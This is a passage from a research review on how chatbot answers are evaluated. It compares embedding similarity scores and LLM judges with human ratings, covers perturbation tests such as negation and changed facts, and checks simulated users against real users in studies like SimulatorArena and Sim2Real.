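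Averaging made a large difference in Nagl and colleagues' larger dataset of 581 published exam cases, where an LLM judge marked the answers instead of people. Across 6,959 single solutions, BERTScore's correlation with the judge's marks was 0.37. When Nagl and colleagues averaged the scores for each of the 12 models, BERTScore's ranking of the models had a *ρ* of 0.97 with the judge's.

### LLM judges on the same labels

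Several of these studies also had LLM judges assess the same answers. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, did so for LAPDOG, a chatbot that plays a described character and looks up short stories to make its replies more interesting. They took 20 conversations, each with one reply from LAPDOG, one from a simpler model that doesn't use stories and one from a person. Two people (one of them Traum) and two LLM judges (OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1) rated the 60 replies from 1 to 5.

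Zhang and Traum computed Pearson's *r* separately for each source of replies and then averaged the results. The correlation between the two people's ratings was 0.44. Correlations between a person and a judge ranged from 0.29 to 0.54 across the four pairs, with an average of 0.43. The three word-overlap scores had correlations between −0.01 and 0.19 with each person's ratings.

The agreement of 0.43 between people and judges is moderate, although Zhang and Traum call it very high. The two people agreed with each other roughly as much, which was not closely. With only 20 conversations, a single correlation of 0.44 has an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.74. The study shows that the judges beat word overlap, but it doesn't show that they beat semantic similarity because it did not include an embedding score.

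The correlations for word overlap are low partly because each one covers replies from a single source, so a score gets no credit for recognising that one model is better than another. But the scores could also mislead about which model is better. LAPDOG's developers trained it using similarity to the reference, and reported higher scores for it than for the simpler model. Zhang and Traum found that the conversations in that test were missing some messages. With the full conversations, LAPDOG did better than the simpler model on one of three overlap scores and worse on two. People and judges on average rated LAPDOG slightly lower (2.43 compared with 2.71), but the difference was not significant.

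The table compares LLM judges with the best similarity score in each study. Each row uses a different kind of correlation, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| Study | What the correlation covers | Best similarity score | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aynetdinov and Akbik | Averages for 12 models | 0.97 (SemScore) | 0.91 (GPT-3.5-instruct) |
| *CausalScore* | Overall preferences between replies, three datasets | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.04 to 0.14 (GPT-4) |
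| Nagl and colleagues | 45 law exam solutions | 0.72 (METEOR) | 0.76 (GPT-5.4-mini) |
| Zhang and Traum | 20 replies per source | 0.14 (word overlap) | 0.43 (average of two judges) |

The LLM judges were clearly better only in the last row. The two 2024 studies used judges that are now far out of date, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. In Aynetdinov and Akbik's study, GPT-4 ranked the models in almost the same order as people did, but it put Alpaca last, while people put it in the middle.

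In the law study, the judge's lead over METEOR is too small to mean much with 45 solutions. The judge is more practical, though, because it gives marks on the graders' own scale. Its average mark was almost identical to theirs, its typical error was 10.8 points, and its pass/fail verdicts agreed with theirs at a *κ* of 0.60. With METEOR, a developer would first have to work out which score corresponds to a pass.

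The judge was also less accurate on solutions by language models, which are the ones developers most want to evaluate. Its correlation with the graders was 0.64 on these, where METEOR reached 0.78, and 0.76 on solutions by people working with or without AI. Nagl and colleagues then tested whether the judge could replace a human grader, with some allowance for its lower cost. It passed the comparison with three of the five graders on solutions by people, but with none on solutions by language models. The five other LLM judges they tried also failed with every grader on solutions by language models. This is weak evidence because there were only 15 such solutions, but it is a reason to check a judge on answers from language models instead of assuming that good results on human writing will carry over.

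## Tests that change one feature of an answer

Correlation studies use answers as the models produced them. Researchers can also alter answers in ways that have an obvious effect on human judgement, then check whether the score changes accordingly. Inserting "not" into a correct answer about freezing rice should lower its score, while rewording the answer without changing its meaning should hardly affect it. Repeating this over many answers gives a failure rate, such as the share of cases in which the false version scores higher than a faithful paraphrase.

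These tests find faults that a high correlation with human ratings can hide. Ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, and a wrong answer is often also vague or off-topic, so a similarity score can rank it low without detecting the error. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) measured how well ten embedding models agreed with human ratings of sentence similarity and how they handled negation. The scores of all-mpnet-base-v2, the model behind SemScore, had a correlation of 0.86 with the ratings. Cao then took the sentence pairs that people considered almost equivalent and used a program to negate the first sentence of each. In 29% of cases, all-mpnet-base-v2 scored the original sentence as more similar to its negation than to its paraphrase.

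### The re-examination of ADEM

Current tests of dialogue scores build on *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019). *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe and colleagues, 2017) introduced ADEM, a learned score that uses embeddings of the conversation, the reference reply and the reply being scored to predict a human rating from 1 to 5. Its correlation with human ratings was about 0.4 even when its developers left one chatbot's replies out of the training data.

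Sai and colleagues took Twitter conversations whose final replies had average human ratings of at least 4, and altered those replies.

| Reply | Mean ADEM score | How often it beat the original reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | – |
| Words replaced with synonyms | 2.83 | 68% |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| Only the nouns kept | 2.73 | 51% |
| Word order reversed | 2.75 | 49% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

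ADEM's scores did not distinguish a good reply from the same reply written backwards, and they were usually higher for a stock phrase than for either. A reply that repeated the conversation back to the user also scored higher than the original, at 3.03. For some alterations, Sai and colleagues used 150 examples to check how the change affected human ratings. People gave replies without punctuation an average rating of 4.83, so that change was harmless. They gave replies reduced to nouns, pronouns and verbs an average of 2.78, but ADEM's mean score for those replies was slightly higher than for the originals.

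Most ADEM scores were close to 2.75, whatever the reply. Lowe and colleagues had noticed this tendency and attributed it to the training method, which penalised large errors so heavily that predicting a score near the average was usually safest. Sai and colleagues add that ADEM's formula tends to place the embeddings of different replies close together.

### Negation

Newer embedding models handle negation better than all-mpnet-base-v2, but not reliably. The eight newer models in Cao's test scored the negated sentence as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was in 23% of cases on average, and the best of them did so in 16%. For example, gte-base-en-v1.5 gave "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a cosine similarity of 0.94 with its negation and 0.82 with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity".

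The failure rate depends heavily on how much the paraphrase changes the wording. People usually negate a sentence by changing a word or two, whereas a restatement can replace almost every word. In the test sentences from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), word overlap with the original (shared tokens as a proportion of all distinct tokens) was about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. Frias tested nine embedding-model set-ups on two tasks, and in 13 of the 18 comparisons every reversal scored as more similar to the original than every faithful restatement did (an AUC of 0).

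That result could mean that embeddings contain no information about negation, or that differences in wording outweigh it. To separate these explanations, Frias wrote two faithful and two unfaithful variants of each sentence, with one of each kind in similar wording and the other in different wording. With wording held equal, the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. On the narrower task of distinguishing a complete reversal from a closely worded paraphrase, the two best models reached 0.79 to 0.90. Good embeddings therefore contain information about negation, but a large difference in wording can easily outweigh it. The test had only 80 pairs, labelled by one person, so the figures for individual models are rough.

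Developers who score real answers can't keep the wording constant. LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building applications with language models, has a grader that, by default, accepts any answer with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the reference. On Frias's pairs, it accepted between 43% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. It accepted right answers only 3 to 18 percentage points more often.

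### Changed names and numbers

Changing one name can make a correct answer false. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, had a language model replace the key fact in 1,000 correct answers. In one answer, the model changed the author of *The Origin of Species* from Charles Darwin to Alfred Wallace. The embedding model sentence-t5-large gave the correct and false versions an average cosine similarity of 0.91.

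The same model gave correct sentences an average similarity of only 0.36 to references that were bare names, such as "Paris". Many question-answering datasets have references like this. A developer who uses them with a threshold of 0.8 would probably reject most correct answers written as full sentences, but would accept many false ones if the references were full sentences too.

In *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026), a language model rewrote passages from encyclopaedia articles, scientific abstracts and stories in a wordier style without changing the facts. It also made a false copy of each passage, nearly identical to the original but with one error, such as "beryllium" instead of "magnesium". A small embedding model scored the false copy higher than the faithful rewrite for similarity to the original on 99.58% of 8,327 test passages. The average similarity was 0.99 for false copies and 0.83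 for faithful rewrites. This failure rate is much higher than Cao's, probably because the rewrites averaged about five times the length of the originals.

Numbers cause a further problem, because a score should drop less for a small error than for a large one. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 embedding models on lengths, weights, volumes and times. Two widely used models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because "2.5" and "7.5" look alike. Kendall's *τ* between embedding similarity and the actual closeness of the quantities averaged 0.36, and the best model reached 0.50.

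Frias examined a working system's embedding-based check, which was supposed to raise an alarm when rewriting changed an instruction's meaning. The check missed all 56 harmful changes, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", which had a cosine similarity of 0.96. The alarm required a similarity below 0.60, and none of the harmful changes scored below 0.83. Changed quantities and weakened obligations were harder to detect than negation.

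### Why embeddings miss small changes

Averaging is part of the explanation. Suppose every token has an embedding of length 1, unrelated to the others, and a program averages them. If two answers of *n* tokens differ in one token, their cosine similarity is (*n* − 1)/*n*. That is 0.90 for 10 tokens and 0.99 for 100, so the same error lowers the score less in a longer answer. If a faithful paraphrase of the 100-token answer replaced half of the tokens with synonyms, each synonym would need a similarity of 0.98 to the original token for the paraphrase to score as high as the answer with the error. Real token embeddings also depend on their context, which can increase or decrease an error's effect on the score.

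But averaging can't be the whole explanation. Adeola's model uses the embedding of the last token, which it computes from the whole text, instead of an average, and the false copies still scored 0.99.

Similarity scores also depend on how the embedding model was trained. Developers train these models to place related texts close together and unrelated ones far apart. If most of the unrelated examples are about other subjects, a model can do this by recognising the subject, so the training does little to teach it to separate "Darwin" from "Wallace". After Hoche and colleagues retrained sentence-t5-large using correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, the average similarity between correct and altered answers fell from 0.91 to 0.45.

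Retraining does not always work so well, and it can make a model worse at other tasks. After Adeola retrained the small model on false copies and faithful rewrites, it still preferred the false copy in 71% of cases. On summaries, the correlation between its similarity scores and experts' relevance ratings fell from 0.41 to 0.12, probably because the training had taught it to penalise any missing fact, and a summary has to leave facts out.

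### What cosine similarity measures

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raise a more basic objection, which is that the cosine similarity of learned embeddings can be arbitrary. They studied simple recommendation models, which learn an embedding for each user and each item, such as a film. To predict how much a user will like a film, the model multiplies the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adds up the results. Here are two versions of a made-up model:

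| | User | Film 1 | Film 2 | Predictions | Cosine similarity of the films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | (2, 3) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 5 and −1 | 0 |
| Version 2 | (2, 30) | (1, 0.1) | (1, −0.1) | 5 and −1 | 0.98 |

The second version multiplies the user's second number by 10 and divides the films' second numbers by 10. The predictions stay the same, but two films that seemed unrelated now seem nearly identical. Steck and colleagues prove that one common training method allows any such scaling, while another allows only one. They expect similar problems in deep networks, which include the models that embed text, but their proof covers only linear models.

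*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the training is at fault, not cosine similarity. If training requires every embedding to have length 1, developers can no longer stretch one dimension freely, because the lengths would change. Bouhsine says that sentence-transformers, the family that includes all-mpnet-base-v2, are trained this way, but concedes that the problem remains for models that aren't. Rescaling embeddings to length 1 after training doesn't solve it. Steck and colleagues also suggest training with cosine similarity as a remedy.

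Arbitrary scaling is unlikely to explain the failures on negation, because all-mpnet-base-v2 fails too and, by Bouhsine's argument, its cosine similarities are well defined. Those similarities reflect the differences that mattered in training, which are not necessarily the ones that make an answer true or false.

Deliberately changing the scaling can help. Cao gave more weight to the dimensions that best separated paraphrases from negations. This raised the average accuracy of the eight newer models from 59% to 75% on a harder test, in which a model has to find the true paraphrase among three sentences with negations and opposites. Their embeddings already contained the information but gave it too little weight. Opitz and Michail tried a similar correction for measurements, but the average *τ* rose only from 0.33 to 0.36.

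### Paraphrase and added length

Paraphrasing should leave a score almost unchanged, and its average effect on embeddings is modest. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) used language models to rewrite the texts in 19 English datasets and retested three embedding models. The models' average benchmark score of 70.5 fell by 2 to 4 points after paraphrasing, and by 3 to 6 points after changes in style or length. Some of this loss may come from rewrites that accidentally changed the meaning.

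A small average loss in score still matters when the competing answer is a near-copy of the reference. In Adeola's test, the false copy scored higher than the faithful rewrite by an average of 0.12 in the quarter of rewrites that were expanded least, and by 0.22 in the quarter expanded most. Extra length therefore lowered the correct answer's score relative to the false one's, even though it added no facts.

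BERTScore may also have trouble with paraphrases because it relies on cosine similarity between BERT embeddings. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou et al., 2022) found that this measure understates how similar common words are, compared with human judgement.

Entailment models, which developers train to recognise whether one text follows from another or contradicts it, are a possible replacement, but they can penalise differences in length too heavily. Hoche and colleagues paired the shortest correct answer to each question with the longest, such as "Charles Darwin" with a full sentence that also gave the year of publication. The long answer implies the short one, but the reverse isn't true because the short one omits the year. The average entailment score, taken in both directions, was only 0.29 out of 1.

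### Broken grammar, repeated context and generic replies

Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, extended the ADEM tests to scores that don't compare a reply with a reference. They tested LLM judges and UniEval, a smaller model trained to answer yes/no questions about a reply's quality. For each conversation, they created up to 20 bad replies in four groups:

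- **Speaker tags:** the reference reply with "teacher:", "agent:" or "user:" in front.
- **Fixed replies:** seven stock phrases, such as "Hello" and "I don't know".
- **Broken grammar:** seven damaged versions of the reference, for example with the words jumbled, repeated or reduced to nouns.
- **Repeated context:** the previous message alone, the previous message followed by the reference, or a background fact. The last of these was possible only in Topical-Chat, where the speakers had facts to discuss.

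The table gives results for 100 everyday conversations from DailyDialog. The percentages are failure rates, so lower is better. "Plain" judges use the rating the model writes. "Weighted" judges average the possible ratings, 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5 give 4.4.

| Score | Kendall's *τ* with human ratings | Speaker tags | Fixed replies | Broken grammar | Repeated context | Average |
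|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 0.56 | 27% | 2% | 5% | 6% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, weighted | 0.53 | 3% | 3% | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Mixtral, plain | 0.51 | 32% | 6% | 10% | 43% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5, plain | 0.51 | 11% | 4% | 6% | 48% | 17% |
| Mixtral, weighted | 0.49 | 19% | 6% | 6% | 35% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5, weighted | 0.49 | 1% | 4% | 3% | 39% | 12% |
| UniEval | 0.35 | 7% | 6% | 3% | 76% | 23% |

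On these conversations, plain GPT-4o had the highest correlation with human ratings, but it failed about three times as often as the weighted version. On Topical-Chat, it again had the highest correlation (0.62) and tied for the lowest average failure rate, 1%. UniEval's failure rate on repeated context was only 4% on Topical-Chat. Vasselli and colleagues suggest that the longer replies in that dataset made repetition easier to recognise.

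Models whose scores correlate similarly with human judgement can have very different weaknesses. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o both had a *τ* of 0.56 on DailyDialog. With "user:" in front of the reply, the older model failed 86% of the time and the newer one 39%. Both models are now far out of date, so the comparison is more useful than the failure rates.

Some of the failures may not be mistakes. Vasselli and colleagues seem to count a tie as a failure, though plain ratings produce many ties, and they didn't ask people to rate the altered replies. GPT-4o failed on 19% of replies without punctuation, but Sai and colleagues' raters gave such replies nearly full marks, so a tie may be correct. A speaker tag is also a much smaller fault than a jumbled sentence.

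### Answers chosen for a high score

Choosing the answer with the highest automatic score tends to favour answers that the score overrates. Sai and colleagues tested this by searching 470,000 Twitter replies for the ones that ADEM rated highest in a given conversation. The original replies had an average ADEM score of 2.75, while those found by an exhaustive search averaged 3.93. In-house annotators gave 250 of ADEM's top-rated replies an average of 1.9 out of 5.

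In one conversation, a user was getting over a cold. ADEM gave 2.9 to a reply hoping the cold would clear up soon and 3.9 to a reply about where to get something autographed. Humans rated the first reply 5 and the second 1.

This is strong evidence that ADEM can score terrible replies above good ones. It is weaker evidence about how much selection reduces agreement with human judgement, because the candidates came from other conversations and most were probably irrelevant. Sai and colleagues don't report human ratings for randomly chosen candidates, and those ratings might have been just as low.

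Developers can also raise a score without improving the answers. Vasselli and colleagues report that in a 2023 competition for AI teachers, adding "teacher:" to replies raised the replies' scores on DialogRPT, a scoring model trained on Reddit discussions.

There is less evidence about training. In Zhang and Traum's small comparison, LAPDOG was trained for similarity to the reference but did not get higher ratings than the simpler chatbot. Neither this result nor the ADEM search shows how quickly agreement with human judgement falls as training continues.

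### How often such answers occur

How many ordinary answers a score misjudges depends on both its failure rate for each type of error and how often that error occurs. Chatbots often get names and dates wrong, for example, but rarely reverse the order of their words. If a score misses 29% of negated answers and one answer in 200 negates the truth, it misses this error in about 0.15% of all answers. If one answer in ten negates the truth, the figure is 2.9%. The tests can't measure how often an error occurs in ordinary use, because researchers choose how many altered answers to include.

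*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) provides some evidence from unaltered answers. It tested whether language models recognise particular people, using an LLM judge to compare each answer with a reference biography. The judge found that the model had not recognised the person in 43,831 of the 128,349 answers that weren't refusals (34%). These answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.80 to the reference, compared with 0.88 for the others, and the two groups overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. Some of these answers were entirely invented biographies that still scored highly because they described the right field of research. The 34% depends on how obscure the chosen people were, so it doesn't apply to chatbot answers in general.

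## Simulated users' ratings compared with real users' ratings

Simulated users are harder to check than similarity scores because simulated and real users each rate their own conversation with the assistant, not the same text. Their ratings can differ because the conversations went differently or because the simulator's rater has different standards from people. A developer needs to know which, since making the simulated conversations more realistic won't correct the rater's standards.

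### Early tests

One early test measured only whether simulated users seemed real. Ai and Litman (2008), in *Assessing Dialog System User Simulation Evaluation Measures Using Human Judges*, asked 30 college students to read conversations with a program that teaches physics. The student was a real person in a quarter of the 180 conversations and one of three simulators in the rest. All three simulators replied with answers that real students had given. The simplest picked an answer at random, whatever the question. The other two gave right and wrong answers about as often as real students did, and one of these also took into account how the student had done on related questions.

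Two people read each conversation and rated, on a five-point scale, whether the student was human. They chose the same point in 22.8% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from random choices. When both readers' ratings were combined, 48.9% of those for real students were "probably human" or "definitely human", compared with 43.3% and 41.1% for the two better simulators and 20.0% for the random one. Ai and Litman had predicted this order, but only the random simulator, which ignored the question, differed significantly from the rest.

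A simulated user that seems real may still rate an assistant differently from a real user. Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of rating using IQA-EVAL, in which one model asks the assistant questions and then scores it. The human ratings came from 3,641 conversations in which 331 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of three early GPT-3 models, then rated its fluency and helpfulness. GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 each held their own conversations with the same three assistants and rated them. The overall Pearson correlation with people's ratings was 0.61 for GPT-4, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for GPT-3.5. Giving GPT-3.5 a persona in some of its conversations, in proportion to how common that type of person was among the participants, raised its correlation to between 0.63 and 0.69.

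When GPT-3.5 and Claude instead rated the conversations that people had held, the correlations were only 0.28 to 0.42. This is odd, because someone's rating should be easier to predict from their own conversation than from a different one. Li and colleagues suggest that models and people pay attention to different things in human conversations. Alternatively, the higher correlations for simulated conversations may involve more averaging, since a simulated conversation has no exact human counterpart.

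GPT-4's ratings had the highest correlation with people's, but its average helpfulness ratings were 0.9 to 1.5 points lower on a five-point scale. With TextBabbage as the assistant, people answered 52% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 in the user's role answered 83% correctly. GPT-4 could answer most of the questions without help, so its ratings are a poor measure of how much an assistant helps.

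### SimulatorArena

Dou and colleagues tested simulated users with nine more capable assistants. SimulatorArena contains 909 human conversations, 450 about maths problems and 459 about writing a document. The crowd workers chose their own problems and topics, and averaged more than 20 minutes per conversation. GPT-4o simulated each worker talking to the same assistant about the same task, and a separate GPT-4o rater scored the simulated conversation from 1 to 10. Because some workers are stricter than others, Dou and colleagues rescaled each worker's ratings using that worker's average and spread.

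They computed correlations over single conversations, over 27 groups and over the nine assistants. Each group contains about 16 conversations on average, all with one assistant and at one of three difficulty levels in maths or for one of three document types in writing. In the headline results, which are for these groups, Spearman's *ρ* rose from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing with a profile of the worker. The table gives *ρ* at all three levels for a simulator that reasons before each message.

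| Task and simulator | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring, no profile | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Tutoring, profile of how the worker interacts | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Writing, no profile | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Writing, full profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

The improvements over groups are statistically significant but probably slightly overstated, because Dou and colleagues tried eight kinds of profile and reported the best one for each task, using the same data to choose it and to test it. All eight beat the simulator without a profile in both tasks, though the weakest reached only 0.62 in tutoring.

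For writing tasks, instructing the simulator only to keep its messages within the length range of the real worker's messages worked as well as a full profile, with a *ρ* of 0.71 over the groups. Most of the benefit of a full profile may therefore come from stopping the simulator from writing too much.

The profiles also give the simulator an unfair advantage, because GPT-4o extracted each one from the real conversation whose rating the simulator was supposed to predict. Some attributes describe how the worker expressed confidence or emotion, so a frustrated worker's profile could indicate that the assistant had done badly. A developer testing a new assistant has to reuse profiles from conversations with other assistants, so any such clue would be irrelevant or misleading.

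The profile made no clear difference to how well the simulator ranked the nine tutors. Without the profile, the simulator already ranked them almost exactly as people did (0.97). The drop to 0.88 with the profile could easily be chance, since there were only nine tutors.

Agreement on the ranking of writing assistants was much lower, with a *ρ* of 0.37, but workers rated most of the assistants almost equally. They gave Phi-3 Medium an average of 5.92, Phi-3 Small 7.45, and the other seven between 8.45 and 8.82. The *ρ* depends heavily on the order of those seven, which another group of workers might have ranked differently. Pearson's *r* over the nine assistants was 0.93 with the full profile, mainly because the simulated ratings reproduced the large gap below the top seven.

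Simulated users' ratings also cluster near the top of the scale. When Dou and colleagues used their best simulators to compare 18 assistants, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for their conduct in writing conversations. Differences of a few hundredths of a point are too small to justify choosing one assistant over another.

### The rater's errors and the simulator's errors

Dou and colleagues also tested the rater by itself on the real workers' conversations. Over the 27 groups, its ratings correlated with the workers' ratings at *ρ* = 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing. This test used no simulator, so any shortfall from 1 comes from the rater or from noise in the workers' ratings.

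| Conversations that the rater read | Tutoring | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real workers | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Simulated users with the best profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Simulated users without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |

In tutoring, the best profile removed most of the loss that the simulator caused. In writing, a substantial loss remained, so developers there would gain more from a better simulator than from a better rater.

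The simulated students also sometimes succeeded where real students failed. Dou and colleagues checked whether each simulated student was right when the real student was right, and wrong when the real student was wrong. For the best profile, F1 (which combines precision and recall) was 0.76 for right answers but only 0.58 for wrong ones. Wrong answers were less common, which makes a high F1 harder to reach, but the result also fits the problem in IQA-EVAL, where simulated users knew too much.

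Making the simulator's messages more lifelike did not reliably make its ratings agree better with real users' ratings. In tutoring, an LLM judge had the most trouble telling real workers from simulated ones when the simulator copied the worker's writing style and message length, picking out the real worker at a rate only 5 percentage points from chance. But this simulator's group-level *ρ* was 0.63, compared with 0.77 for one that the judge could recognise more easily.

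*UXBench Pro* (2026) found a similar mismatch. Giving simulators examples of a user's earlier messages made their wording more like that user's for 11 of 12 models, but improved their predictions of the user's explicit feedback for only three of the ten models with complete results. Realistic behaviour may be a better guide to a simulator's accuracy than realistic wording. *SimEval-IR* (2026) tested simulated users of search engines and found that simulators whose clicks were more like real users' tended to rank search systems more accurately. The correlation between distance from real behaviour and accuracy was −0.43, so checking clicks is informative but can't replace checking the rankings themselves.

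### Ratings of single conversations

Naous, Boutilier and colleagues used SimulatorArena to test their simulators, which rate each reply before writing the next message. Ratings from prompted versions of Google's Gemma 3 models correlated with the workers' ratings at *ρ* = 0.24 to 0.34, depending on the model's size. For trained versions, *ρ* was 0.38 to 0.40.

These figures look far worse than the 0.77 and 0.70 that Dou and colleagues reported, but the two studies measured different things:

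| | Dou and colleagues | Naous, Boutilier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations rated | New ones held by simulated users | The original ones held by real workers |
| Source of the rating | A separate GPT-4o rater, once per conversation | The simulator, after each reply, then averaged |
| What the correlation compares | 27 group averages | 909 single conversations |
| *ρ* | 0.77 in tutoring, 0.70 in writing | 0.38 to 0.40 for both tasks together |

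Most of the difference probably comes from averaging. Over single conversations, Dou and colleagues' best profiles had a *ρ* of 0.36 in tutoring and 0.33 in writing, close to the figures for the trained simulators. This comparison is still uneven, because the simulators in SimulatorArena had to produce a conversation that went as well or as badly as the real one, whereas the trained simulators only had to read it. The trained simulators' correlations therefore don't show how well they would do after holding the conversation themselves.

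Training helped small models most. It raised *ρ* from 0.24 to 0.38 for the smallest Gemma model, which has 4 billion parameters, but by only 0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10) for the largest, which has 27 billion. Most of the improvement was in writing, where *ρ* for the smallest model rose from 0.07 to 0.27. None of the three Gemma models improved significantly in tutoring.

Three Qwen models trained in the same way also reached correlations of 0.39 to 0.40. The six models differ ninefold in size but reached almost the same correlation, which suggests that something other than size limits it. The limit may come from the training data, whose ratings Gemini estimated from transcripts, or from noise in the workers' ratings. Each conversation has only one user, so nobody can measure this noise by averaging several users' ratings. If it were as large as in Müller and colleagues' single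 ratings of satisfaction, even a perfect simulator could reach a correlation of only about 0.55.

Studies of other tasks also find weak agreement with individuals. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) took pairs of replies that a user of a role-playing chatbot had rated differently in the same session, and tested whether a model could tell which one the user preferred. With rules written for each of the five users, the model was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. This rose to 61% when it could also see the user's next message. Results ranged from 53% to 74% across users, so an average can hide large differences in how predictable people are.

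*PRISM-X* (2026) provides a better baseline by measuring how consistently people rank the same models. It compared simulated and human rankings in 1,855 trials with 497 people. The simulated rankings matched individuals' preferences better than chance, but less closely than people agreed with themselves. Noise in human ratings therefore does not explain all of the disagreement between simulated and real users.

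### The Sim2Real study

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared simulated and real users on the customer-service test τ-bench. In the study, 451 people played the customers in all 165 tasks (115 in retail and 50 in airline service, according to *Lost in Simulation*). Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The customer-service agent was always GPT-5.2, so differences in the results come from the customers.

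People wrote much shorter and blunter messages than GPT-4o did when it played the customer. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. They used a polite expression in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person typed only a name and postcode, and the agent at first failed to find the account. GPT-4o replied in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight.

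After each conversation, people filled out a survey rating whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, how smoothly the conversation went, how they felt about its questions, how well it performed overall and whether they would use it again.

#### The User-Sim Index

The researchers combined these comparisons into the User-Sim Index, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a simulator matches people. It is the average of six components. Four describe behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how they ask for or express clarification, and how they react to errors. Each behavioural component averages several measures, such as the share of polite messages, using this formula:

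closeness = 100 × 2 × (smaller of the two values) / (simulator's value + people's value)

GPT-4o's closeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) ≈ 48 for polite messages and 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) ≈ 7 for very short messages. The fifth component is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. For this component, tasks are sorted into five levels of difficulty by how often the agent succeeded with simulated users. The sixth is 100 minus the average gap between simulated and human survey ratings, as a percentage of the scale.

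DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators, 76.0, while people compared with each other scored 92.7. Two Claude models had far lower totals, but each did best of all the simulators on one component.

| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 22.1 | 26.4 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 55.7 | 71.2 |
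| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 72.1 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 56.9 | 48.9 |
| Success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 85.7 | 91.9 |
| Survey ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 78.3 | 72.7 |
| **User-Sim Index** | 92.7 | 76.0 | 61.8 | 60.3 |

The index is a poor basis for choosing a simulator for one particular purpose. Communication style accounts for about 7 of the 17 points between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, but a developer who only wants an accurate success rate might reasonably ignore style and choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose calibration error of 8.1 points equalled the error between groups of people. For survey ratings, the best choice would be Claude 3 Haiku, although its average error was still about 22% of the scale.

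The human score for survey ratings also looks too high. It implies that people's ratings differed by an average of only 2.6% of the scale, even though different people had separate conversations. In SimulatorArena, two people with the same maths problem and assistant usually gave different ratings. The human figure in the Sim2Real study may therefore come from comparing averages, which would make it an unfair standard for simulators. But this can't explain much of the overall gap. Even if people had scored only 74.3 on this component, the same as DeepSeek-V3.1, their index would be 88.9.

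#### Generous ratings and easy customers

To separate differences in rating from differences between conversations, the researchers examined GPT-5.1's ratings of conversations that people had held. GPT-5.1 rated the experience much more highly than people did. On average, its ratings were 1.11 points higher for the agent's human-likeness, on a three-option scale, and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again, on a five-option scale. Its overall scores were higher by 18% of the scale. But its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's, by 0.15 points.

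Subtracting the same amount from all of GPT-5.1's ratings would therefore not correct them. Each survey question would need a different correction, and the study can't show whether those corrections would work for another agent.

The agent also succeeded more often with most general-purpose models acting as users than with people. It passed τ-bench's automatic check in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The researchers attribute this to simulators that volunteer information, stay cooperative when the agent makes mistakes and rarely express frustration. This seems plausible, but they did not vary these behaviours one at a time to measure the effect of each.

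All four simulators trained specifically to imitate users or people gave lower success rates than humans did. The researchers think these simulators were bad at following the task instructions, rather than realistically difficult. UserLM-8b, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic, which weakens the earlier argument by Naous, Laban and colleagues that UserLM-8b's lower success rates on coding and maths problems were more realistic.

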